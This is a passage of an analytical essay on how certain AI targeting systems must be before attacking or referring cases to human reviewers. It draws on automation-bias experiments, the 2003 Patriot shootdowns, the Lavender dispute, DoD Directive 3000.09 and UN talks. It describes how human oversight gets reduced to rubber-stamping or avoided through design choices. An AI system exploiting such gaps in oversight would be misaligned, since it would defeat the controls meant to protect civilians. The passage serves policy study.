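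Part of Haque's answer is that soldiers must accept whatever risk is necessary to reach the required certainty, and must hold their fire if they can't or won't. Beyond that, they must take further precautions unless these would add substantially more risk for the soldiers than they would remove for civilians. *Deontological Distinction in War* gives more weight than Haque does to soldiers' duties to one another. It also argues that, above the required certainty, Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die.

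People who disagree about the exact weights can still rule out some limits. If everyone agrees that a wrongful strike is at least 1,000 times as bad as a referral, the limit must be at least 0.999. A commander who wanted 0.95 would have to argue that the delay caused by a referral was unusually dangerous.

### A limit that falls under pressure

Commanders will often be able to argue for a lower limit. Suppose a headquarters handles 100 automatic actions on a quiet day with a certainty limit of 0.95. In a major battle, it handles 1,000 a day, referrals take longer, and the limit falls to 0.80. If every action only just meets the limit, the number of errors rises from 5 to 200 a day, a fortyfold increase for ten times as many actions.

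Chow's rule requires less certainty when referring a decision to a human would do more harm, and the risk dial that Lowrance and colleagues propose works in the same direction. The French and British declarations on protecting troops also loosen the rule of doubt when the danger is greatest. This is sometimes justified, as when a launcher is about to fire. A long queue of referrals is a weaker reason, because its length depends partly on how many analysts the army employs. If an army halved the number of reviewers, every referral would take longer, and the formula would then lower the required certainty.

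The army could calculate the harm from delay as if headquarters were properly staffed, so that a shortage of reviewers wouldn't lower the limit. It could also set a minimum that nobody in the field can change, though who should set it is a separate question. Soldiers will sometimes die because a weapon didn't fire, and the minimum will hold only if the army is prepared to accept this.

Jefferies's article for The Cove suggests requiring a second officer to approve a strike recommended by AI if the expected damage or the chance of harming civilians exceeds a set threshold. The unit would write down this threshold and the longest delay it would allow before the operation begins, while nobody has to decide within 90 seconds.

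### The case for stating the number

An officer who attacks without complete certainty accepts some chance of error, even if nobody writes it down. A machine also has to use some threshold, and people already set one before they launch a Harpy loitering munition. The choice is therefore often whether to use a threshold that outsiders can examine.

The published parts of the report on the Mosul strike refer to "a level of confidence" but don't specify how high it was. If staff had recorded a figure of 0.90 for each of 100 strikes, investigators could later check whether about 90 of the targets were what the staff had thought. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the coalition's own figure. Some of those civilians died near genuine targets, so the journalists'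 figure doesn't measure how often targets were misidentified, but it does show that people working without a stated number can be very wrong about their results.

Breeze (2023) argued in evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry that autonomous weapons can't comply with the law without an agreed standard for the intelligence behind an attack. Such a standard would have to cover the age and quality of the intelligence as well as the probability. Otherwise, a probability score based on a ten-year-old record could meet it.

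The main risk in publishing a limit is that officers will treat it as permission to strike. They could defend a wrongful strike by saying that the machine's certainty was 0.96 and the limit was 0.95, even if one more pass by a drone would have shown children in the yard. The rules should therefore forbid the machine to act alone when its certainty is below the limit, and still require any further check there is time to make when its certainty is above it.

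## Whether referring a case to a person improves the decision

The third premise is that people handle doubtful cases better than the machine would. A reviewer can correct the machine's wrong answers but can also overrule its right ones, so the effect of a referral depends on both:

change in the share of right answers = *E* × *c* − (1 − *E*) × *s*

Here *E* is the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and *s* is the chance that the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one.

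Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of wrong answers and makes 10 per cent of right ones wrong. If the machine is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, the change in accuracy is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.05, so accuracy rises from 70 to 75 per cent. If the machine is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, the change is 0.05 × 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.075, and accuracy falls from 95 to 87.5 per cent. The same reviewer therefore improves accuracy on low-scoring cases, where the machine is wrong more often, but reduces it on high-scoring ones. This is a good argument for a limit that refers only the low-scoring cases to a person.

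The cases that an uncertainty limit refers to a person are the hardest ones. Suppose an analyst gets 98 per cent of easy cases right and 68 per cent of hard ones. If one case in ten is hard, the analyst is right 95 per cent of the time overall. If the limit refers only the hard cases, the analyst is right 68 per cent of the time. An army that tested its analysts on ordinary detections would greatly overestimate their accuracy on the referred cases.

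Dusk, distance and camouflage make images hard for both people and software to interpret. A reviewer is more likely to do better than the machine if they have information it lacks, such as a radio report from a patrol near the target.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

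Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants judged whether an aeroplane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which these features were partly or fully hidden and the time limit was ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they answered, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

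Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from AI, so people relied on AI more when they were less able to check it. The predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since about half the advice was right. The participants also had little skill for bad advice to override. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance.

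Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent.

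These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, when there was no wrong advice to follow. The paper's statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These figures are a better guide to what happens when a machine makes a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of these should have included AI advice. That makes 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 that the paper counts. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

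The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the study can't establish this. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the civilians, and were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but not for every difference between the groups.

The experiment may also understate automation bias in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting display may show the recommendation first. The analysis of wrong advice left out the harder rounds because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden in them, so nobody could check the advice. Referred cases are likely to resemble those rounds more than the easier ones.

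Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As an example of the opposite mistake, they say that the crew of the American warship Vincennes rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner before shooting it down in 1988.

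### Scores, sets and words on the screen

Both experiments varied how the adviser was described, as having had "extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after the first description and 4.6 per cent after the second. The figures for the comparable civilians were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment, the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other one, so responding to the description could not make the cadets more accurate. Their response does suggest that officers will act on such descriptions, which makes a misleading one dangerous.

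Unlike these descriptions, a confidence score changes from case to case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested such scores on a civilian task in a 2020 paper on confidence and explanation in AI-assisted decisions. The scores helped people judge when to trust the AI, but this alone did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors, such as an analyst would get from a patrol's radio report.

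In a 2024 randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same overall success rate. A set such as {rocket launcher, lorry} shows an analyst which two possibilities to tell apart, without offering a single answer to accept. But if the object is a fire engine and the set leaves that out, the analyst may not think of it.

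Intelligence agencies often express probability in words. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analysts, "very likely" covers 80 to 95 per cent and "almost certain" covers 95 to 99 per cent. Scores of 0.81 and 0.94 would both be "very likely", although the first implies about three times as many errors, while 0.96 would be "almost certain" despite being almost the same as 0.94.

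In a 2018 study of more than 888,000 geopolitical forecasts, Friedman and colleagues found that rounding the numbers to match words such as "very likely" made the forecasts less accurate. This favours using numbers to record a judgment and to apply a limit. It doesn't show that an officer with a minute to decide will make better use of "0.94" than of "very likely". A number also looks precise even if nobody has checked it, so a display might do better to add a test result, such as "detections with this score were right 88 times in 100".

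### The Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements. Nine succeeded against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory). The count leaves out any occasions when a crew correctly held fire, so it can't show how many mistakes people prevented.

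The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew checked for the coded signal that friendly aircraft send but received none, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, they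 had little information that the system did not have, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have revealed the mistake.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone took a second look. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a U.S. Navy F-18. The officer either didn't know about the mode or had forgotten it. A limit that switches between modes case by case could cause the same confusion far more often.

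Hawley traces both shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Tests had revealed that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. The designers expected operators to handle whatever the system couldn't, and paid little attention to whether people could do so. A referral rule relies on its reviewers in the same way. An Army board concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley recommended more expert crews and a system designed so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, which suggests he thought people could improve those decisions under better conditions.

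### Lavender and the twenty-second review

A much larger dispute about human review concerns Lavender, the Israeli army's system for identifying suspected fighters in Gaza. Longreads (2024) summarises a report in *+972 Magazine* that relied on unnamed intelligence officers. According to the report, early in the war the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the machine had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One officer described being a "rubber stamp" and spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure that the target was male. That check would not detect a male civilian whom Lavender had marked as a fighter.

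The Israeli military denies this account. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. It also described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", according to The Cove.

The two accounts conflict over whether officers had to examine the evidence. They conflict less over the time spent, because the military described what analysts must do, while the officer described what happened in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the legal and ethical issue is whether anyone analyses a target between the machine's initial assessment and the strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions within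 seconds were probably wrong. They also think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. If so, the dispute is mainly about how much confidence commanders should have required.

If the account of twenty-second reviews is right, automation bias may not be the main explanation. An officer who approves names quickly because the army permits it isn't necessarily trusting the machine too much. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction in general terms, noting that procedures can direct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Better training for reviewers would do little to fix that, but changing their orders could. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would help establish what happened.

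### Four analysts and 214 cases an hour

Reviews can also be short because there are too many cases for the available reviewers. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". A limit on uncertainty is supposed to help by referring only some of the cases, but whether it does depends on the number of reviewers.

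In the earlier example based on Geifman and El-Yaniv's results, a program with 1,000 detections a day referred 40 under a 5 per cent error target and 214 under a 1 per cent target. Suppose instead that the 1,000 detections arrive every hour, and that the headquarters has four analysts, who each take five minutes to review a detection carefully.

The 40 cases need 200 minutes of work, and the four analysts have 240 minutes between them each hour. The 214 cases need 1,070 minutes, which would take 18 analysts. If the four keep to five minutes per case, they finish 48 an hour and the queue grows by 166. After three hours, a new case has about 500 others ahead of it and will wait more than ten hours, by which time a mobile launcher will have gone.

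The analysts could clear all 214 by spending only 67 seconds on each. Suppose that they get 10 per cent of cases wrong when they have enough time and 25 per cent wrong when they hurry:

| | 5 per cent target | 1 per cent target |
|---|---|---|
| Cases referred each hour | 40 | 214 |
| Time available for each | 6 minutes | 67 seconds |
| Errors in cases the machine handles | 47 | 7 |
| Errors by reviewers | 4 | 54 |
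| Total errors | 51 | 61 |

The stricter target produces more errors in total, although the machine itself makes far fewer. It would be the better choice if hurried analysts got less than about 20 per cent of cases wrong. With 18 analysts and unhurried reviews, the total would fall to about 28 errors. To choose a limit, an army therefore needs to know how its reviewers perform at the speed the limit will force on them, as well as how the machine performs in tests.

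In practice, the work would arrive less evenly than this. If half an hour's detections arrived in five minutes, four analysts could fall behind even with the looser target. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* lists handling many simultaneous inputs that would overwhelm a person among the benefits of automation. A strict limit gives up some of that benefit at the busiest moments.

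### The dispute over late human override

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Two articles from West Point's Modern War Institute disagree about what to do instead.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a Modern War Institute article that a last-minute human override is the least trustworthy way to fix a machine's errors in combat. In his example, intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, and soldiers who see one have to judge it by its movements, timing and distance from known threats. Santoro argues that engineers can in principle build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

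Santoro wants senior people to decide during design how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, rather than leaving it to each operator. Setting a limit on uncertainty would do this. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing individual ones. He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model trained on past data by saying that an exhausted operator is no better prepared for a new situation.

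His argument is convincing for an operator with half a second to veto a shot. It is weaker when there is time to find something out, because Santoro is explicitly criticising overrides by people who know no more than the system does. A soldier who can radio a patrol that has just searched the van can learn something the system doesn't know. And even if engineers could in principle model a cue, the drone overhead may not recognise it.

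Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for keeping the decision to kill with a person at the scene. In August 2009, his platoon of U.S. Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

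Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would not let it make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he doubts a pattern-matching machine can judge which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean.

The firefight is weak evidence for his conclusion, since a trained leader who was there made the mistake. It better supports using software to check people. It also illustrates the problem of shared errors, because several sources agreed and the decision was still wrong. His example of the child is a stronger argument, but it rests on a claim about what machines can't do, which would need testing on current systems.

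Santoro keeps people in design and monitoring, and Ramos wants machines to inform decisions, so their positions are closer than they look. They differ over who should make the final decision about a particular target in a street. A 2026 monograph from the US Army War College Press, which sets out Deveraux's framework, is closer to Santoro's view. It recommends that the Pentagon define human judgment across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

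A report from CNA, an American research organisation, proposes judging such arrangements by how well they prevent mistaken attacks. That suggests an experiment. Testers could collect several hundred cases that a limit would refer, all with known answers, and give the same cases to three groups:

- software that follows a rule fixed in advance
- officers who see the sensor data but not the software's recommendation
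- officers who see both

The testers would vary the time allowed, from ten seconds to ten minutes, and whether the officers could ask for more information. If Santoro is right, the software will do at least as well as the officers when they have little time and can't learn anything new. The officers will do better in a crowded street even under those conditions if Ramos is right. If officers do better only when they can ask questions, an army would gain more from improving its communications than from adding another approval step.

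Researchers would have to count wrongful attacks and missed threats separately, because an officer who refused every attack would never kill a civilian by mistake but would miss every threat. The aircraft experiments can't replace this one. Their advice was right or wrong at random, so they couldn't compare people with a working system, and their cases weren't selected for a machine's uncertainty.

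## What current rules require and what they leave undecided

The fourth premise is that someone is responsible for the limit on uncertainty and for what the machine does within it. An army could satisfy it with a rule that states who sets the limit, who may change it, how testers check it and who is responsible if an attack that met the limit kills the wrong people. Existing rules give much detail on people, testing and approval, but almost none on how sure a machine must be.

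### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mainly requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 U.S. government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

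Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

This is a kind of referral rule, but it depends on the commander's constraints rather than on doubt about the target. Suppose a drone has orders to search a ten-kilometre square for an hour. It must stop or ask once the hour is over, but until then this rule would not prevent it from attacking an object that scored 0.60, unless the constraints included a minimum score. The directive's wording allows such a minimum but doesn't require one.

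Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Whether the review applies depends on how the weapon will be used, as four uses of the same classifier show:

| Use of the classifier | Category in the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone finds launchers, and an operator selects each one it attacks | Semi-autonomous | No |
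| A drone attacks launchers that score above 0.95 and refers the rest | Autonomous | Yes |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself, and the crew can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous, for local defence | No |
| A program at headquarters ranks launchers for staff to consider | Outside the directive, if it isn't a weapon system | No |

The second row affects any proposal to switch between levels of autonomy case by case. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review, so a drone that refers 99 targets in 100 to a person needs the same approvals as one that refers none. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

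Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive doesn't give figures for these levels or thresholds, so limits of 0.95 and 0.999 would both be compatible with it.

When officials say that a human is always in the loop, they describe a stricter policy than the directive's. If that policy governed attacks, no score could allow a weapon to attack by itself. Under the directive, a high enough score could allow it once the senior officials had approved the weapon.

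### The revision and the Senate's draft

In early June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. By law, the secretary of defence must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but a notice to the committees is not a public announcement. The 2023 edition is the latest whose contents are known.

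Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what the revision would consider, and told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as an official and co-wrote the automation-bias experiments, was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

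The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add more specific duties, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would run a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

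If the supervision rule applies throughout an attack, it would require at least a human on the loop and exclude a weapon like the Harpy, which may be impossible to call back. That would be a big change and would seem inconsistent with the rest of the draft, which urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. If the rule only requires that an operator be able to cancel the mission before launch, much less would change.

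The draft also bans the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This puts the decision in Reed's "never" category. The ban doesn't cover the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

The committee finished its draft of the bill on 10 June. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it later that month, and its provisions are not binding unless they become law.

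### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to allow that use, arguing that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough, but it did not reject such weapons in principle. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

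The disagreement was partly about the first premise, that a machine's estimates can be trusted in war, and partly about who gets to judge. Just Security notes that the dispute brought the directive's definitions into public debate. The directive could not have settled the dispute, because it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons and has no figure for "reliable enough". To resolve the question, an engineer would have had to ask which task Claude was to perform, in what conditions, and how many wrongful attacks were acceptable. A model that summarises radio intercepts for a drone needs very different tests from one that chooses the drone's targets.

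A supplier can therefore set a limit by contract, in this case by ruling out one use altogether. Such a limit gives no protection against a competitor's model. It also puts a private company in charge of a military decision, which is the Pentagon's best argument against it. The best argument for it is that the company knows its model's weaknesses better than its customer does.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

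The main US allies use similar language. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists principles of responsible use, among them reliability, which requires testing within well-defined uses, and governability, which includes being able to switch a system off. Australia's 2019 paper for the UN talks described a "system of control" with checks at every stage from design to the review of an operation.

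"Involvement", "judgment" and "control" mean different things. Suppose an officer chooses the area and type of target for a drone, launches it and can't call it back. The officer was certainly involved and arguably exercised judgment, but much less clearly had control. A state could therefore field this drone if it had agreed to require human involvement, but perhaps not if it had agreed to require human control.

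None of these policies sets a minimum level of certainty. Australia's approach comes closest to combining several limits, because it doesn't depend on one person pressing a button at the end. But a weapon can still pass a series of checks without anyone having tested it at the confidence score it will act on.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

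The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would prohibit using such weapons if their effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It says states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. They should also be able to deactivate it in time, "and/or" fit it with a means of destroying or disabling itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall could satisfy this provision by destroying itself after a set time.

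A cap on the number of attacks is the draft's closest equivalent to a limit on uncertainty. If a state allowed a weapon 20 attacks, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, one would be wrong on average. The cap limits the total damage, which requiring 95 per cent certainty for each attack would not do, but a weapon that was right only half the time could also comply with the cap. Some participants in earlier discussions complained that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

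The chair revised the draft again in September 2026. According to the session's automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed a paragraph because "shall" sounded like a treaty to some states, while "should" might weaken their existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. Australia broadly supported the new text, and Britain stressed that it had to be legally and operationally sound. Governments can evidently accept the same phrase while disagreeing about what it obliges them to do. In a further United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

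The convention's review conference in November had to decide the next step. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian diplomat proposed a slower schedule, with a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but a UN majority can't override the convention's consensus rule.

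On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty".

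A binding international rule is therefore unlikely before 2028, and nothing in the draft suggests it would include a number. For now, anyone who wants to use a limit on uncertainty has to fill the gaps in national policy.

### Who sets the limit and who may lower it

Suppose the Pentagon approves a drone that attacks launchers by itself when its software identifies them with a confidence score of at least 0.95. During a battle, a brigade commander with a long queue of targets referred for human review lowers the threshold to 0.80. The directive requires commanders to use weapons in a way that is consistent with their testing and approval, so whether the commander may make this change depends on what the approval covered. If the approval specified 0.95, a setting of 0.80 falls outside it, but if it mentioned only "a suitable confidence threshold", the commander can argue that 0.80 was suitable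 for that battle.

Several officials or bodies could set the limit. The directive already has the under secretary for research oversee work on minimum thresholds, and the three officials who approve a weapon could add a figure of their own. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also set the limit. The Pentagon wants the command working by October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its mission is to spread unmanned weapons quickly, which would give it a reason to set the limit low.

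The obvious remedy is to write the limit into the approval and let commanders raise it, but allow only the officials who set it to approve lowering it. The UN draft would help prevent the machine from lowering the limit itself, because it would bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. If the limit counts as one of those parameters, a person would have to approve each reduction made by a formula that lowered the required certainty whenever the queue grew.

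This remedy has two weaknesses. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review in an emergency, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. And raising the limit isn't always safe. In the earlier example with four analysts, a stricter target sent them so many cases that total errors rose from 51 to 61. For a gun that defends a ship, a higher limit can let a real missile through. A commander would need guidance on raising the limit as well as a ban on lowering it.

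### Which measure counts and what proves it

A contract that requires "95 per cent confidence" leaves the supplier free to choose what that means. It could mean the score on each detection, the share of launchers the program finds, or the share of its attacks that are correct. For a language model, the figure could also depend on how engineers extract it. Two suppliers could truthfully report 95 per cent for weapons with very different error rates.

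For a weapon that attacks by itself, the most useful measure is the share of its attacks that would be wrong, tested separately for each kind of place where it will operate. An army should also require testers to report the share of cases the weapon refers to a person. Neither measure would detect errors in the records that testers treat as correct.

The directive's key term, "unintended engagement", is similarly unclear. The directive defines it as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building that an old database lists as a barracks but that is now a school, and the missile hits it. The officer meant to hit the building but didn't mean to hit a school, so the definition doesn't settle whether the engagement was unintended. A testing office that counted only missiles that went to the wrong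 place as failures would record this attack as a success.

How much evidence "sufficient confidence" requires is also unsettled. It could mean a hundred test cases or a hundred thousand. The Senate's draft would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for checking that weapons work as anticipated, but the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Suppose the office could have paid to check 3,000 detections by a new weapon, but after the cut could pay to check only 1,000. If it found no mistakes in 3,000 checks, it could be 95 per cent sure that at most 0.1 per cent of such detections were wrong. If it found none in 1,000, it could only be as sure that the error rate was at most 0.3 per cent. At 1,000 attacks a day, the upper limit on expected mistakes would rise from one a day to three.

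A repository of incidents would add evidence from actual use, which tests can't fully reproduce. But it would rely on units' reports, so it would miss mistakes they never discovered, such as hitting a farmer's lorry.

### When an update needs a new review

Suppliers often change their models, so a weapon that an army approved in January may run different software by June. The same limit can then have a different effect. For example, an update that rescaled the confidence scores, as temperature scaling does, could lift many detections over a limit of 0.90.

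The directive requires appropriate testing after any change made since a weapon's first operational tests, to check that safety features still work. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The UN draft similarly asks states to review changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon chooses and attacks targets. In September the chair of the UN talks told delegates that the text now used "material", because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" may be no clearer to an engineer who has to decide whether to stop a release.

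Suppose that 98 per cent of a drone's attacks are right when officials approve it, and that each monthly update lowers that share by 0.3 percentage points. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the share is 94.4 per cent and the drone makes almost three times as many mistakes. The directive compares a modified weapon with the version that officials approved, not with last month's, so someone who reads it carefully would catch the decline, but somebody has to keep a running total of the changes.

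An army could replace "substantially" with specific triggers. It might require a new review if anyone lowers the limit, if the error rate on a fixed set of test cases has risen by more than half since the last approval, if the supplier replaces the underlying model, or if the weapon moves to a region it wasn't tested in. In the example above, the second trigger would require a review after the fourth update, when the error rate had risen from 2 to 3.2 per cent.

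The fixed test set would slowly go out of date as the enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage, and small changes in a low error rate are hard to measure without a very large set. Triggers also slow useful updates. The directive itself requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. If the enemy starts to disguise lorries as launchers, keeping the old software is more dangerous than updating it. A sensible rule would let emergency updates make the weapon more cautious at once, for instance by referring every lorry, and require review only for changes that let it attack more.

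### Software outside the weapons rules

A classifier used in an autonomous drone needs two senior reviews, but the same classifier needs neither when it runs at a headquarters and produces a list of targets. The UN draft doesn't cover such software either. The software reported to have recommended the school at Minab as a target was of this kind. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but they don't set a required level of certainty either.

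The exclusion gives developers an incentive to add an approval button, since that lets them avoid the senior review. If an officer then approves 200 recommendations an hour, each gets an average of 18 seconds, but formally a human has selected every target. Just Security raises a related problem with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps. If one agent picks the sensor, another finds the target and a third proposes the strike, it isn't clear where they fall in the directive's categories, or whether "the weapon" is still the right thing to regulate.

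The Senate's draft also covers military AI more generally. It would forbid the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, though NOTUS points out that the text doesn't specify what this would look like.

Jefferies's Australian proposal is more practical. It would require a second officer's approval when the expected damage or risk to civilians exceeds a set level. This requirement depends on the harm a mistake would do and not on what the software is called, so a developer can't avoid it by adding a button. But it relies on an estimate of civilian harm. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the estimate may be too low to trigger a second review. Even if a second officer does review the strike, both officers may approve it because they are looking at the same wrong record.

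### Allies with different limits

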